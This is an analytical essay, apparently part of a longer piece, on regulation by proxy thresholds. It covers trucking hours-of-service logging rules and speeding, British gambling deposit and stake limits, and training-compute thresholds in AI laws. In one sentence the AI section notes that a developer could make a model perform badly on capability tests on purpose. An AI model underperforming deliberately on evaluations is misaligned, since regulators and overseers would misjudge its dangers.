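The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) forecast that electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued the avoided crashes at about $575 million a year. The Government Accountability Office puts the rule's cost at about $1.8 billion a year and its benefits at about $3 billion. Most of the benefits came from reduced paperwork, so by FMCSA's own figures the safety gains alone would not have covered the cost.

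The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, opposed the rule. The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Regulatory Evaluation of Electronic Logging Devices* (2024) disputes how the agency built its crash forecast.

### Why a fixed clock rewards speed

Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. to take a load 600 miles. She expects three hours of loading and other stops, then ten hours of driving at 60 miles an hour, so she should arrive at 7 p.m. But loading takes two hours longer than planned, which leaves her nine hours to drive before her 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m. At 60 miles an hour, she will be 60 miles short.

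With a paper log, she could drive until 9 p.m. and write down a false starting time. With the device, she has to stop at 8 p.m., rest for ten hours and arrive at 7 the next morning. Or she can drive 7 miles an hour faster, averaging 67, and arrive at 8 p.m., 11 hours earlier, without breaking the hours rule.

FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a trip made under this kind of pressure. Lisa and Lee Schmitt came on duty at 9 a.m. to haul a load of eggs from Minnesota to Iowa, but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them from leaving until 2 p.m. They had a six-hour drive and had to stop by 11 p.m. They arrived with time to spare, but if traffic had left them still half an hour away at 11 p.m., they would have missed their appointment at 9 the next morning.

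Driving faster also brings in more money on a day without delays. In 11 hours a driver covers 660 miles at 60 miles an hour and 715 at 65. At FreightWaves' average rate of $2.34 a mile, the extra 55 miles bring in about $129 before costs. A driver with a paper log could earn the same amount by driving another 55 minutes at 60 miles an hour.

This pressure existed before the devices. FreightWaves cites a 2018 federal study that linked an extra 15 minutes of waiting to a 6.2% higher expected crash rate. Drivers may speed to make up for a long wait, but they may also be more tired after it.

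### Fewer hours violations, but no fall in crashes

The main evidence on the rule comes from *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), which uses records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The paper compares a control group of eight such companies with small carriers, most of which had waited until the rule forced them to switch.

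The authors use a method called difference-in-differences. They subtract the change at the large companies from the change at the small ones, because bad weather or a busy year for freight should affect both groups. They attribute the remaining change to the rule.

Among carriers with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43%, while unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, rose by 26%, according to a summary by the Walton College of Business, where Balthrop works. Small carriers' crashes did not fall compared with those of the large companies, and may have risen.

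The authors also give simpler before-and-after figures for owner-operators in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*:

| Owner-operators | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% | 8.0% under light enforcement, 6.0% under strict |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | 248 | 356 |

The second row shows a rise of about 43%, compared with 6.5% at large carriers. The 43% figure is larger than the paper's 26%, probably because the paper adjusts for other changes between the two years. Owner-operators' weekly crashes rose by 11.6% from 2017 to 2018, while large carriers' crashes fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

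Scott and colleagues explain the results with offence displacement, a theory from criminology that some people switch to a different offence when the authorities watch one more closely. Electronic logs made extra driving hours hard to hide, so drivers who needed the miles had more reason to speed. The log doesn't record speeding as a violation, so any harm from it belongs in U in the inequality from the first section. Replacing extra hours with speeding may be bad for safety, because the evidence linking unsafe driving to fatal truck crashes is much stronger than the evidence for fatigue.

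A simpler possible reason crashes did not fall is that drivers were already careful during their illegal hours, so removing those hours would prevent few crashes even if nobody drove faster afterwards. According to an earlier version of the paper, described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019), a driver who crashed after exceeding the hours limit faced serious legal trouble. Drivers therefore had a strong reason to be careful. But this explanation wouldn't account for the rise in unsafe-driving violations.

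### How strong the evidence for displacement is

The data cover less than nine months under the rule and only five months of strict enforcement. Drivers were still learning to plan around the devices, and some may since have dropped customers who kept them waiting. A rise in speeding during those months might not have lasted.

The eight control companies also differ from a person with one truck. Large carriers can often leave a full trailer at a warehouse and pick up another, while a small carrier has to wait for loading. Many large fleets also limit their trucks' speed voluntarily, so their drivers could not have sped up much in 2018, which was a busy year. If small carriers responded to the demand by driving more miles at higher speeds, the comparison would include some of that response in the devices' estimated effect.

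The paper tries to account for this with an index of freight shipments and with registration records, which show when new carriers enter the business. Neither measures the miles small carriers drove. If those miles rose by 11.6%, owner-operators' crash rate per mile did not change, but the forecast fall in crashes would still not have happened.

Violations are an imperfect measure of behaviour because they depend on which trucks the police stop and what they write down. The study adjusted for the number of inspections, but officers may stop a truck because they see it speeding, so the inspected trucks are not a random sample. The study also counts having no log at all as an intentional violation, and a device that keeps a log automatically can eliminate that offence without shortening anyone's working day. The 43% fall in hours violations therefore doesn't mean that drivers spent 43% fewer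 hours over the limit.

Crash records are less vulnerable to this problem, because a crash is recordable only if someone dies or needs treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle has to be towed. Like the patient survey used to check English hospitals' waiting times, they are separate from the number the rule was meant to improve. The evidence that crashes did not fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that speeding rose.

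One reply from the industry disputes the speeding figures. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after and said that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He credited tracking systems that can report a truck's speed to its owner, which carriers often buy along with the logging devices.

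Bryan's result could be right for the industry as a whole even if drivers at small carriers sped up. A company can use a speed report to discipline an employee, but an owner-operator's report would go only to himself. However, the article gives no figures for the fall, and more than three of Bryan's eight "before" months came after drivers had started using the devices. His claim also fits poorly with the 6.5% rise in unsafe-driving violations that Scott and colleagues found at large carriers.

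### The government's earlier study

Before the rule took effect, FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) found that trucks with electronic logs had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them, after adjusting for the year, the carrier and other safety equipment. Researchers at Virginia Tech used data from 2008 to 2012 from 11 carriers, mostly large ones, whose trucks drove 15.6 billion miles and had 82,943 crashes.

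The result looks weaker when broken down by type of crash:

| Type of crash | Estimated change for equipped trucks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 12% fewer | 10% to 14% fewer |
| Preventable crashes | 5% fewer | 2% to 8% fewer |
| Federally recordable crashes | 1% fewer | 8% fewer to 6% more |
| Fatigue-related crashes | 1% fewer | 20% fewer to 22% more |

If the devices work by keeping tired drivers off the road, fatigue-related crashes should have fallen the most. The researchers say they had too few recordable and fatigue-related crashes to detect a benefit for either type. That is true of fatigue-related crashes, where the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit. It is less convincing for recordable crashes, because the data included almost 9,000 of them and the interval rules out a fall as large as 12%. Most of the overall improvement must have come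 from minor crashes. OOIDA's *The Truth about ELDs* (2021) also argues that the study does not support the agency's case for the rule.

The results also varied widely among carriers. Only six of the 11 had trucks in both groups. Before adjustment, equipped trucks crashed less often at three of these carriers and more often at the other three. At one carrier, the equipped trucks' crash rate was 80% higher.

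These companies had also chosen to install the devices, sometimes along with other safety measures. One company's crash rate fell by 45%, but it had started using crash-prediction software around the same time. A large company can also use electronic logs to plan better driver schedules. The 2014 study's findings may therefore be accurate for companies that chose the devices but a poor guide to what happens when the law requires a driver who works alone to use one.

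### Deaths after the rule

Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, also used a difference-in-differences method to study road deaths before and after the rule. He found no reduction and some evidence of an increase. This supports the doubts about the rule, but the official forecast is hard to test using deaths. Crashes involving trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the 26 deaths that FMCSA hoped to prevent were about 0.5% of the total. If deaths occurred independently, chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about 69 from one year to the next, so the devices could have saved as many lives as the agency predicted without a visible effect on the yearly figures.

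Longer trends don't settle the question either. According to FreightWaves, fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% from 2016 to 2020, but traffic changed in many ways in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% by 2023. Those figures start after the rule took effect, so they can't show what it changed.

### Capping speed or loosening the clock

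If drivers respond to a limit on hours by speeding, the government could limit speed too. In 2025 the Department of Transportation withdrew a 2016 proposal to require speed limiters on heavy trucks. OOIDA opposes limiters. When the first version of the Scott paper appeared, OOIDA's foundation warned that safety advocates might use the results to argue for limiters, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*.

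A limiter set at 65 miles an hour would have stopped the driver in the example from averaging 67. But she would still have had a reason to hurry, and she could have followed other vehicles more closely or skipped a check of her brakes.

FMCSA is reexamining the hours limit. In November 2025 it proposed a study of how crash risk varies with drivers' schedules, and in April 2026 it moved ahead. The study will combine electronic logs with crash and inspection records. Land Line's *FMCSA moving forward with crash risk study* reports OOIDA's objection that logs show how long drivers were on duty, not whether they were tired. The agency replied that logs do show how long drivers have been awake and what opportunity they had to sleep, and that it will adjust for the time of day.

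The agency's answer is reasonable, but drivers who have the opportunity to sleep may not sleep. Inspection records could also help test the displacement theory, because they include speeding violations. Researchers could check whether these become more common as a driver's 14 hours run out.

Two pilot programmes will test looser rules. One lets drivers pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours a day, including while they wait at a warehouse. The other lets them divide their ten hours of rest more evenly, for example into two five-hour periods. The current rules require one of the periods to be at least seven hours long. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA advances hours of service pilot programs for truck drivers*, nine drivers tried each programme in 2026, and FMCSA plans to start the full pilots in 2027 with 256 drivers in each.

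With a two-hour pause, the driver in the example could keep to 60 miles an hour and arrive at 9 p.m. without breaking the rules. She would be driving 15 hours after she started work, the kind of long day the window is supposed to prevent. That might be safe if she slept during the pause, but the pilot also lets drivers pause the clock while they work at the warehouse.

FMCSA considered a similar pause for its 2020 revision of the rules. It dropped the idea after people warned that carriers and warehouses could pressure drivers to use it for the companies' convenience, according to The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock*. OOIDA supports the pilot but shares this concern. A warehouse that could decide when drivers paused the clock would have even less reason to load their trucks promptly. The agency says it will watch for longer waits during the pilot.

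The pilot is too small to show an effect on serious crashes. If its 256 drivers cover the same distance as the average truck in the 2014 study, they will drive about six million miles in four months. At that study's crash rate, they would have three or four recordable crashes. FMCSA will have to rely on other measures, such as sleep and alertness. Measuring speed would also be useful, because if the fixed clock makes drivers hurry, they should slow down on the days when they pause it.

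## Deposit, loss and stake limits in gambling

The trucking rules cap a driver's hours, and some drivers may have sped up to make up for the lost time. Great Britain's rules for online slot machines instead limit how fast a game can run and how much each spin can cost, but not how long anyone can play.

### Four kinds of limit

A deposit limit caps the money a gambler pays into an account in a day, week or month. A loss limit caps stakes minus winnings over a similar period. A stake limit caps the money at risk on a single bet, and a speed limit sets a minimum time between bets.

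Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-setting in online gambling*, compared the laws of 30 European countries. They found compulsory limits in 11 countries but legal maximums for deposits, losses or total bets in only seven. Where the law sets no maximum, some operators have accepted limits of millions of euros a month.

| Limit | Great Britain | A stricter example |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Voluntary, separate for each operator | Germany: compulsory, normally at most €1,000 a month across all licensed operators |
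| Net losses | Voluntary, separate for each operator | Norway: compulsory, at most NOK 7,500 (about €640) a month on online casino games |
| Stake | Compulsory: £5 per spin on online slots, £2 for players under 25 | Germany: €1 per spin |
| Speed | Compulsory: at least 2.5 seconds per spin on online slots | Norway: the faster the game, the lower the maximum stake |

British operators must present a financial limit as the default choice, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, but customers can decline it. The effect of a voluntary limit also depends on whether it counts withdrawals. Suppose a customer deposits £100, wins, withdraws £80 and then wants to deposit that £80 again. A gross deposit limit of £100 stops her because it ignores withdrawals, while a net limit of £100 subtracts them and lets her continue. Since 30 September 2026, operators have had to offer the gross kind and may call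 only that kind a "deposit limit", according to *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) from the Gambling Commission, Great Britain's gambling regulator.

A limit is weaker when it applies to each account rather than to the person. Belgium caps deposits at €200 a week on each website, or about €870 a month. That is slightly lower than Germany's €1,000, but a Belgian with accounts on two websites can deposit about €1,730 a month, and each further account adds another €870. In the inequality from the first section, K is the number of accounts. Germany keeps K at 1 for licensed operators by recording every customer's limit and deposits in a central register.

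### Why the same loss harms people differently

Suppose two people each lose £400 in a month. One takes home £8,000 and gives up a weekend away. The other takes home £1,600, usually has £200 left after rent, food and bills, and is now £200 short on the rent. The harm per pound, r, differs between these two people. It also rises as the second person's losses grow, because the first £200 comes out of spare money and the next £200 comes out of the rent.

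*Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines*, a survey of Swedish gamblers, found that the share of income spent on gambling and the time spent gambling predicted harm, but how often people gambled did not. The study suggests a limit of 5% of net income, which would be £400 a month for the first person and £80 for the second. The link between spending and harm is a correlation. Many participants had sought treatment for gambling, so the right limit for the general public may be lower.

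Marionneau and colleagues found no European country with a limit defined by income, and they suggest a limit of 5% or 10% of income. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* had earlier described a Dutch plan to bar deposits above 30% of income. A limit based on income would still not account for a gambler's debts, savings or children, and somebody would have to verify each gambler's income.

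### An evening on a British slot machine

The average loss on a slot machine depends on three numbers:

expected loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × operator's share

The Gambling Commission requires at least 2.5 seconds per spin, so a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour. The operator's share is the part of all stakes that it keeps after paying out winnings. For all British online gambling in the last quarter of 2025, figures in PressGiochi's *Regno Unito. Raccolta di gioco a 4,5 miliardi £ nel Q4 2025* (2026), an article from an Italian gambling news site, imply a share of about 5.4%. With 5% as a round figure for slots, a player who stakes the maximum at full speed loses on average:

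£5 × 1,440 × 5% = £360 an hour

For a player under 25, the figure is £144. Neither rule limits the share the operator keeps, so both amounts would double if it kept 10%.

From 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., the older player loses £1,800 on average. Suppose the standard deviation of a single spin's result is five times the stake, or £25. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of spins, so over 7,200 spins it is about £2,120. If the totals follow a bell curve, about one player in six will lose more than £3,900.

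A second account raises the average loss to £3,600 if the player runs games with two operators at once. Using the accounts one after the other doesn't raise it, because she could have played all evening on the first. With deposit limits, extra accounts let her deposit more even when she uses them in turn.

Norway ties the maximum stake on each slot game to how long the game lasts, allowing NOK 10 per second up to NOK 100. A player can therefore stake up to NOK 36,000 an hour, about €3,070, compared with about €8,600 in Britain. If the operator keeps 5%, a player staking that much loses an average of NOK 1,800 an hour, and the daily limit of NOK 4,000 on online casino losses stops a player losing at that rate after a little over two hours.

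### What happened after Britain capped stakes

Most British players lose far less than £360 an hour. In January to March 2026, the average slots session had 124 spins and cost the player £3.82, according to AlienWP. If the operator keeps 5% of stakes, the average stake was about 60p.

The £5 cap on slots stakes affects few spins. For play before the cap, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to consultation* (2024) gives the share of spins above £5 as 0.06% in one place and 0.6% in another. The larger figure fits better with its forecast that the cap would cut operators' slots revenue by 5.2%, because at 0.06% those spins would have had to average more than £50 each. About 20% of customers staked over £5 at least once a year, but even players whom operators rated as high-risk mostly played at low stakes. The cap does little to limit losses that build up over thousands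 of 60p spins.

The £5 cap began in April 2025 and the £2 cap in May. By the first quarter of 2026, slots revenue after winnings was 12% higher than a year earlier, and the number of spins was 7% higher. This doesn't prove that the caps failed, because there is no comparison group. If they reduced revenue by 5.2%, as forecast, it would have risen by about 18% without them.

The Gambling Commission's figures also show shorter sessions, with 12% fewer lasting over an hour and the average falling from 17 minutes to 15. But the number of sessions rose by 18%, so total playing time was about the same or slightly higher. Some operators had changed how they measure sessions, according to PressGiochi's *Nel Q3 2025-2026, il GGY si è attestato a £1,5 miliardi* (2026), which covers the previous quarter.

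### Trials of voluntary limits

The best evidence on voluntary limits comes from a randomised trial, *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019). It took place at Paf, a publicly governed operator in Finland's Åland Islands. Paf's software assigned new customers to one of three prompts to set a deposit limit, or to no prompt. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played slots.

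| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Median weekly limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it | Limit-setters who reached it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | €40 | 41% | 74% |
| At registration | 45.0% | €50 | 31% | 47% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | €50 | 29% | 53% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | €50 | 39% | 61% |

The prompts led many more people to set limits but did not measurably reduce losses. About 79% of customers lost money, with or without a prompt. If the paper uses natural logarithms, prompted customers who lost money lost about 8% less than unprompted customers who did, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more.

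That interval does not rule out a useful effect on the people who set limits. The prompts raised the share of gamblers who set limits by about 29 percentage points. If limits cut the losses of these additional limit-setters by 20%, average losses would fall by only about 6%, too little for this trial to detect. For the most active tenth of gamblers, the interval runs from 30% less to 56% more, so the trial provides very little evidence about the people most likely to come to harm.

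Customers could remove a limit after a seven-day wait, and the researchers couldn't see whether anyone gambled elsewhere. Paf also funded Ivanova's doctoral position, but the finding was unflattering to the industry, and the researchers object to operators marketing this kind of voluntary limit as protection.

The trial also shows that comparing people who set limits with people who don't can mislead, because the result depends on who chooses to set one. In the group without a prompt, customers who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none, probably because heavy gamblers sought one out. In the group prompted at registration, customers who kept their limits lost about a third less than those who set none.

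In a later experiment, Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages about deposit limits to users of Australian betting sites. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, 0.71% of those who received a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't. The people who set limits then gambled less, but this is only a correlation because they chose to set them.

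### Evidence from compulsory limits

A compulsory limit avoids low uptake but may still restrict almost nobody. The betting company bwin imposed deposit limits on all its customers. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 customers exceeded them in two years, and that the gambling of those 160 was slightly worse afterwards.

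During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sweden imposed a temporary weekly deposit cap that applied to each operator separately. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy gamblers who had reached the cap at one operator. Many said the cap had helped them, and few reported negative effects. But many also went on to gamble with other operators, and online casino play elsewhere was especially common among those at risk of gambling problems. The results are self-reported, so they can't show how far anyone's total spending fell.

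In Norway, state monopolies run online gambling, so a loss limit covers most of the legal market. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* found that people who set higher limits in 2021 generally gambled more heavily in 2023 and were more likely to be at risk of problems. A high limit may have allowed the heavier gambling, or heavy gamblers may have chosen high limits. The result can help an operator identify customers at risk, but it doesn't measure what the limits prevented.

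Germany's monthly limit comes closest to what many researchers recommend, because it is compulsory and applies to each person across licensed operators. However, the authorities can let customers deposit up to €10,000 a month if they prove every year that they can afford it and accept a loss limit of at most 20% of the new deposit limit. With closer monitoring, up to 1% of an operator's active customers can deposit as much as €30,000 a month. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation of the German system, so in early 2025 its effect on spending and harm was still unknown.

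In 2022 the Swedish state-owned operator Svenska Spel limited customers aged 18 and 19 to deposits of SEK 1,000 (about €88) a month. By the company's own estimate, the share of them with potentially harmful gambling fell from 9% to 3%. However, teenagers who reached the limit could have opened an account with another operator.

### The warning about illegal sites

Operators warn that strict limits push customers to unlicensed sites, which have no limits and no duty to help anyone in trouble. Nearly all the industry bodies that answered the British consultation asked for a £10 stake cap, and DCMS gave a lower risk of displacement as one reason for choosing £5. Losses on illegal sites belong in U in the inequality.

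The warning is reasonable but hard to test. Official figures come from licensed operators, so a customer who moves to an illegal site looks the same in them as one who stops gambling. The Swedish survey found that customers moved to other operators, but these may have included licensed competitors. The rise in British slots revenue after the cap makes a mass departure unlikely, although some heavy gamblers could have left unnoticed. Even if nobody moved to illegal sites, operators would have a financial reason to oppose limits, because they earn much of their revenue from a few high spenders.

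### Checking whether gamblers can afford their losses

In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments, in which a credit reference agency checks a high-spending customer's record for defaults, arrears and debt plans. The assessment is triggered by a threshold and does not cap spending. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, gives these thresholds for net deposits:

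| Stage | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

If the assessment finds financial difficulties, the operator should consider responding, for example by sending the customer less marketing or helping them set a deposit limit. During the early stages, the Gambling Commission will not punish an operator for failing to act. In November, it said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

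The case for the checks is that high spenders are two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year, and people with debts can least afford further losses. This doesn't show that gambling caused the debts.

The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents operators, says the checks don't work reliably. The council's chief executive, Grainne Hurst, argues in Racing Post's *Call for 'clear answers' on whether affordability checks work* that operators will have to restrict flagged customers, so the check is in effect a judgement about what those customers can afford. The council also says that different agencies gave inconsistent results in the pilot. Rhodes replies that where agencies differ, one has most likely missed some of a customer's difficulties. If so, a false alarm is less likely, but the result may depend on which agency the operator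 uses.

Many gamblers object to financial assessments on principle, because betting is legal and nobody checks their credit record when they buy a car. They may also dislike giving financial information to a company that profits from their losses. The Commission will forbid operators to use the data commercially and says that 97% of assessments will need no documents from the customer. It also accepts that many operators' existing document checks are unpopular and may drive people to illegal sites. A customer with no debts might therefore face less intrusion than now, provided that operators stop asking for bank statements.

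The thresholds also don't depend on income. The slot player who loses £1,800 in an evening would trigger an assessment in the final stage but not in the first. A 30-year-old who loses £900 of her £1,600 take-home pay every month would never trigger one, because she loses £2,700 in 90 days. She would get only an older, simpler check of public records such as bankruptcies, which now applies at £150 a month, according to LBC's *High-spending online gamblers to face financial risk assessments*. A threshold of £2,000 in 90 days for everyone would include her, but would also open the credit records of many people who can easily afford to lose that much.

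## Computing-power thresholds in AI law and chip export rules

Britain's Gambling Commission uses the size of a customer's deposits to decide whose finances to check. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use the amount of computation used to train an AI model to decide which developers must assess its dangers and report on them. The AI laws set thresholds rather than caps, so a developer that accepts these duties may train a model of any size. American export rules went further and barred companies from selling certain chips to China without a licence. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded with new chips that fell just outside the rules.

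### What lawmakers count

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for many language models:

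training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Five thousand of these chips would need nine or ten weeks to train the model, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

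Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, are much harder to measure than compute. A regulator can test for them only once a model exists, and a developer could deliberately make its model do badly on the test. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model.

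Compute is only indirectly connected to danger. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. None of these links is perfect, so even Heim and Koessler, who defend the thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### Three laws and their conditions

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties |
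|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish safety protocols |

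Under the EU law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as a light-touch law that relies on transparency. The law's computing-power threshold counts later rounds of training as well as the first, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

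New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier version defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train its most powerful models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced this test with California's revenue condition. A start-up that spends $200 million on training but has little revenue would have counted as large before and no longer does, although its model is no less dangerous.

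### Why capability needs less compute over time

Here, the unit counted in the first section's inequality is one training operation, and r is the harm the resulting capability could do per operation. Several developments raise r without any change in the law.

More efficient training is one way a capability can fall below a computing-power threshold. Developers find better methods and data, so a given capability takes less computation each year. If the requirement halves every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today will take 5 × 10^24 in two years, half the EU threshold.

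Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^25 operations. It then generates two trillion tokens of text for training a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 in all. The smaller model has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including those two trillion, which takes another 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

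The Commission's guidelines count the computing power the large model uses to write training text for the smaller one, unless that text is publicly available, but they don't count the large model's own training. The smaller model's total is therefore 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Including the large model's training would bring the total to more than six times the threshold. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the final definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* refers only to computing power.

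The third development is computation at the time of use, known as inference. A model can write out long reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI rules, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. In the regimes it examined, the survey found no compute threshold that attaches duties to inference.

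Lawmakers can't fix this by adding inference to the count. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Trying a hard problem 10,000 times takes 2 × 10^18 operations, so a user would need to run five million such problems to reach 10^25. The user could get a much better answer to one problem while adding almost nothing to the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. It also notes that gains from extra inference can level off, so a user who gave an old model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it.

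### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the company's GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train either model, but GPT-5 probably took less, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

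Epoch's explanation involves two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training, in which the developer improves it for particular purposes. Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In 2024 they found post-training methods that teach models to reason through problems, which let them match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

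A tenfold saving in computing power would bring a model from just above California's threshold to just above the EU's. Epoch stresses that its tenfold estimate is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the test.

The comparison shows that compute no longer ranks models reliably, but GPT-5 could have used less compute than its predecessor and still be above the legal threshold. Researchers had already estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch's estimate also covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The Commission's guidelines exclude experiments whose only contribution is what people learn from them, so a developer can use a lot of compute to find a more efficient training method without adding to the count.

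### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

The fullest critique of compute thresholds came before GPT-5. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. A model with fewer parameters doesn't always use less compute, because it can train on more data, but Llama-3 8B did use less. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the Commission's formula it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. However, both models were below 10^25 operations, so the example is weak evidence about the models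 these laws cover.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of number, and that the count treats a model with safety training as no less risky than one without. On the second point, the Commission has since said that a developer can't avoid the EU's duties by showing that it has added safeguards, although the safeguards may help it meet them.

Some loopholes came from the wording of the rules. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for others. A developer could qualify for the higher threshold by keeping biological sequences just under half of its training data.

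Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the tests should determine which safeguards a model needs. The filter spares most developers and regulators any work on models very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler also consider the filter hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. They regard better methods as natural progress rather than evasion.

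Compute differs from the proxies in the first section because it did track capability at first. It weakened as developers made training cheaper, which they would have wanted to do whether or not anyone regulated them. No one can prevent this, so lawmakers have to keep revising the threshold, just as the Treasury would have had to keep raising its cash-reporting threshold to offset inflation.

It is hard to say whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because less compute now produces the same capability. But chips also get cheaper, so more developers cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. A lower threshold would cover still more. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed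 percentage of each year's models, used alongside an index of other measures. That would keep the number manageable, but the percentage would be the same whether all of a year's models were harmless or most were dangerous.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for registration and similar duties by arguing that a mistake only means some unnecessary paperwork for a company. That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones.

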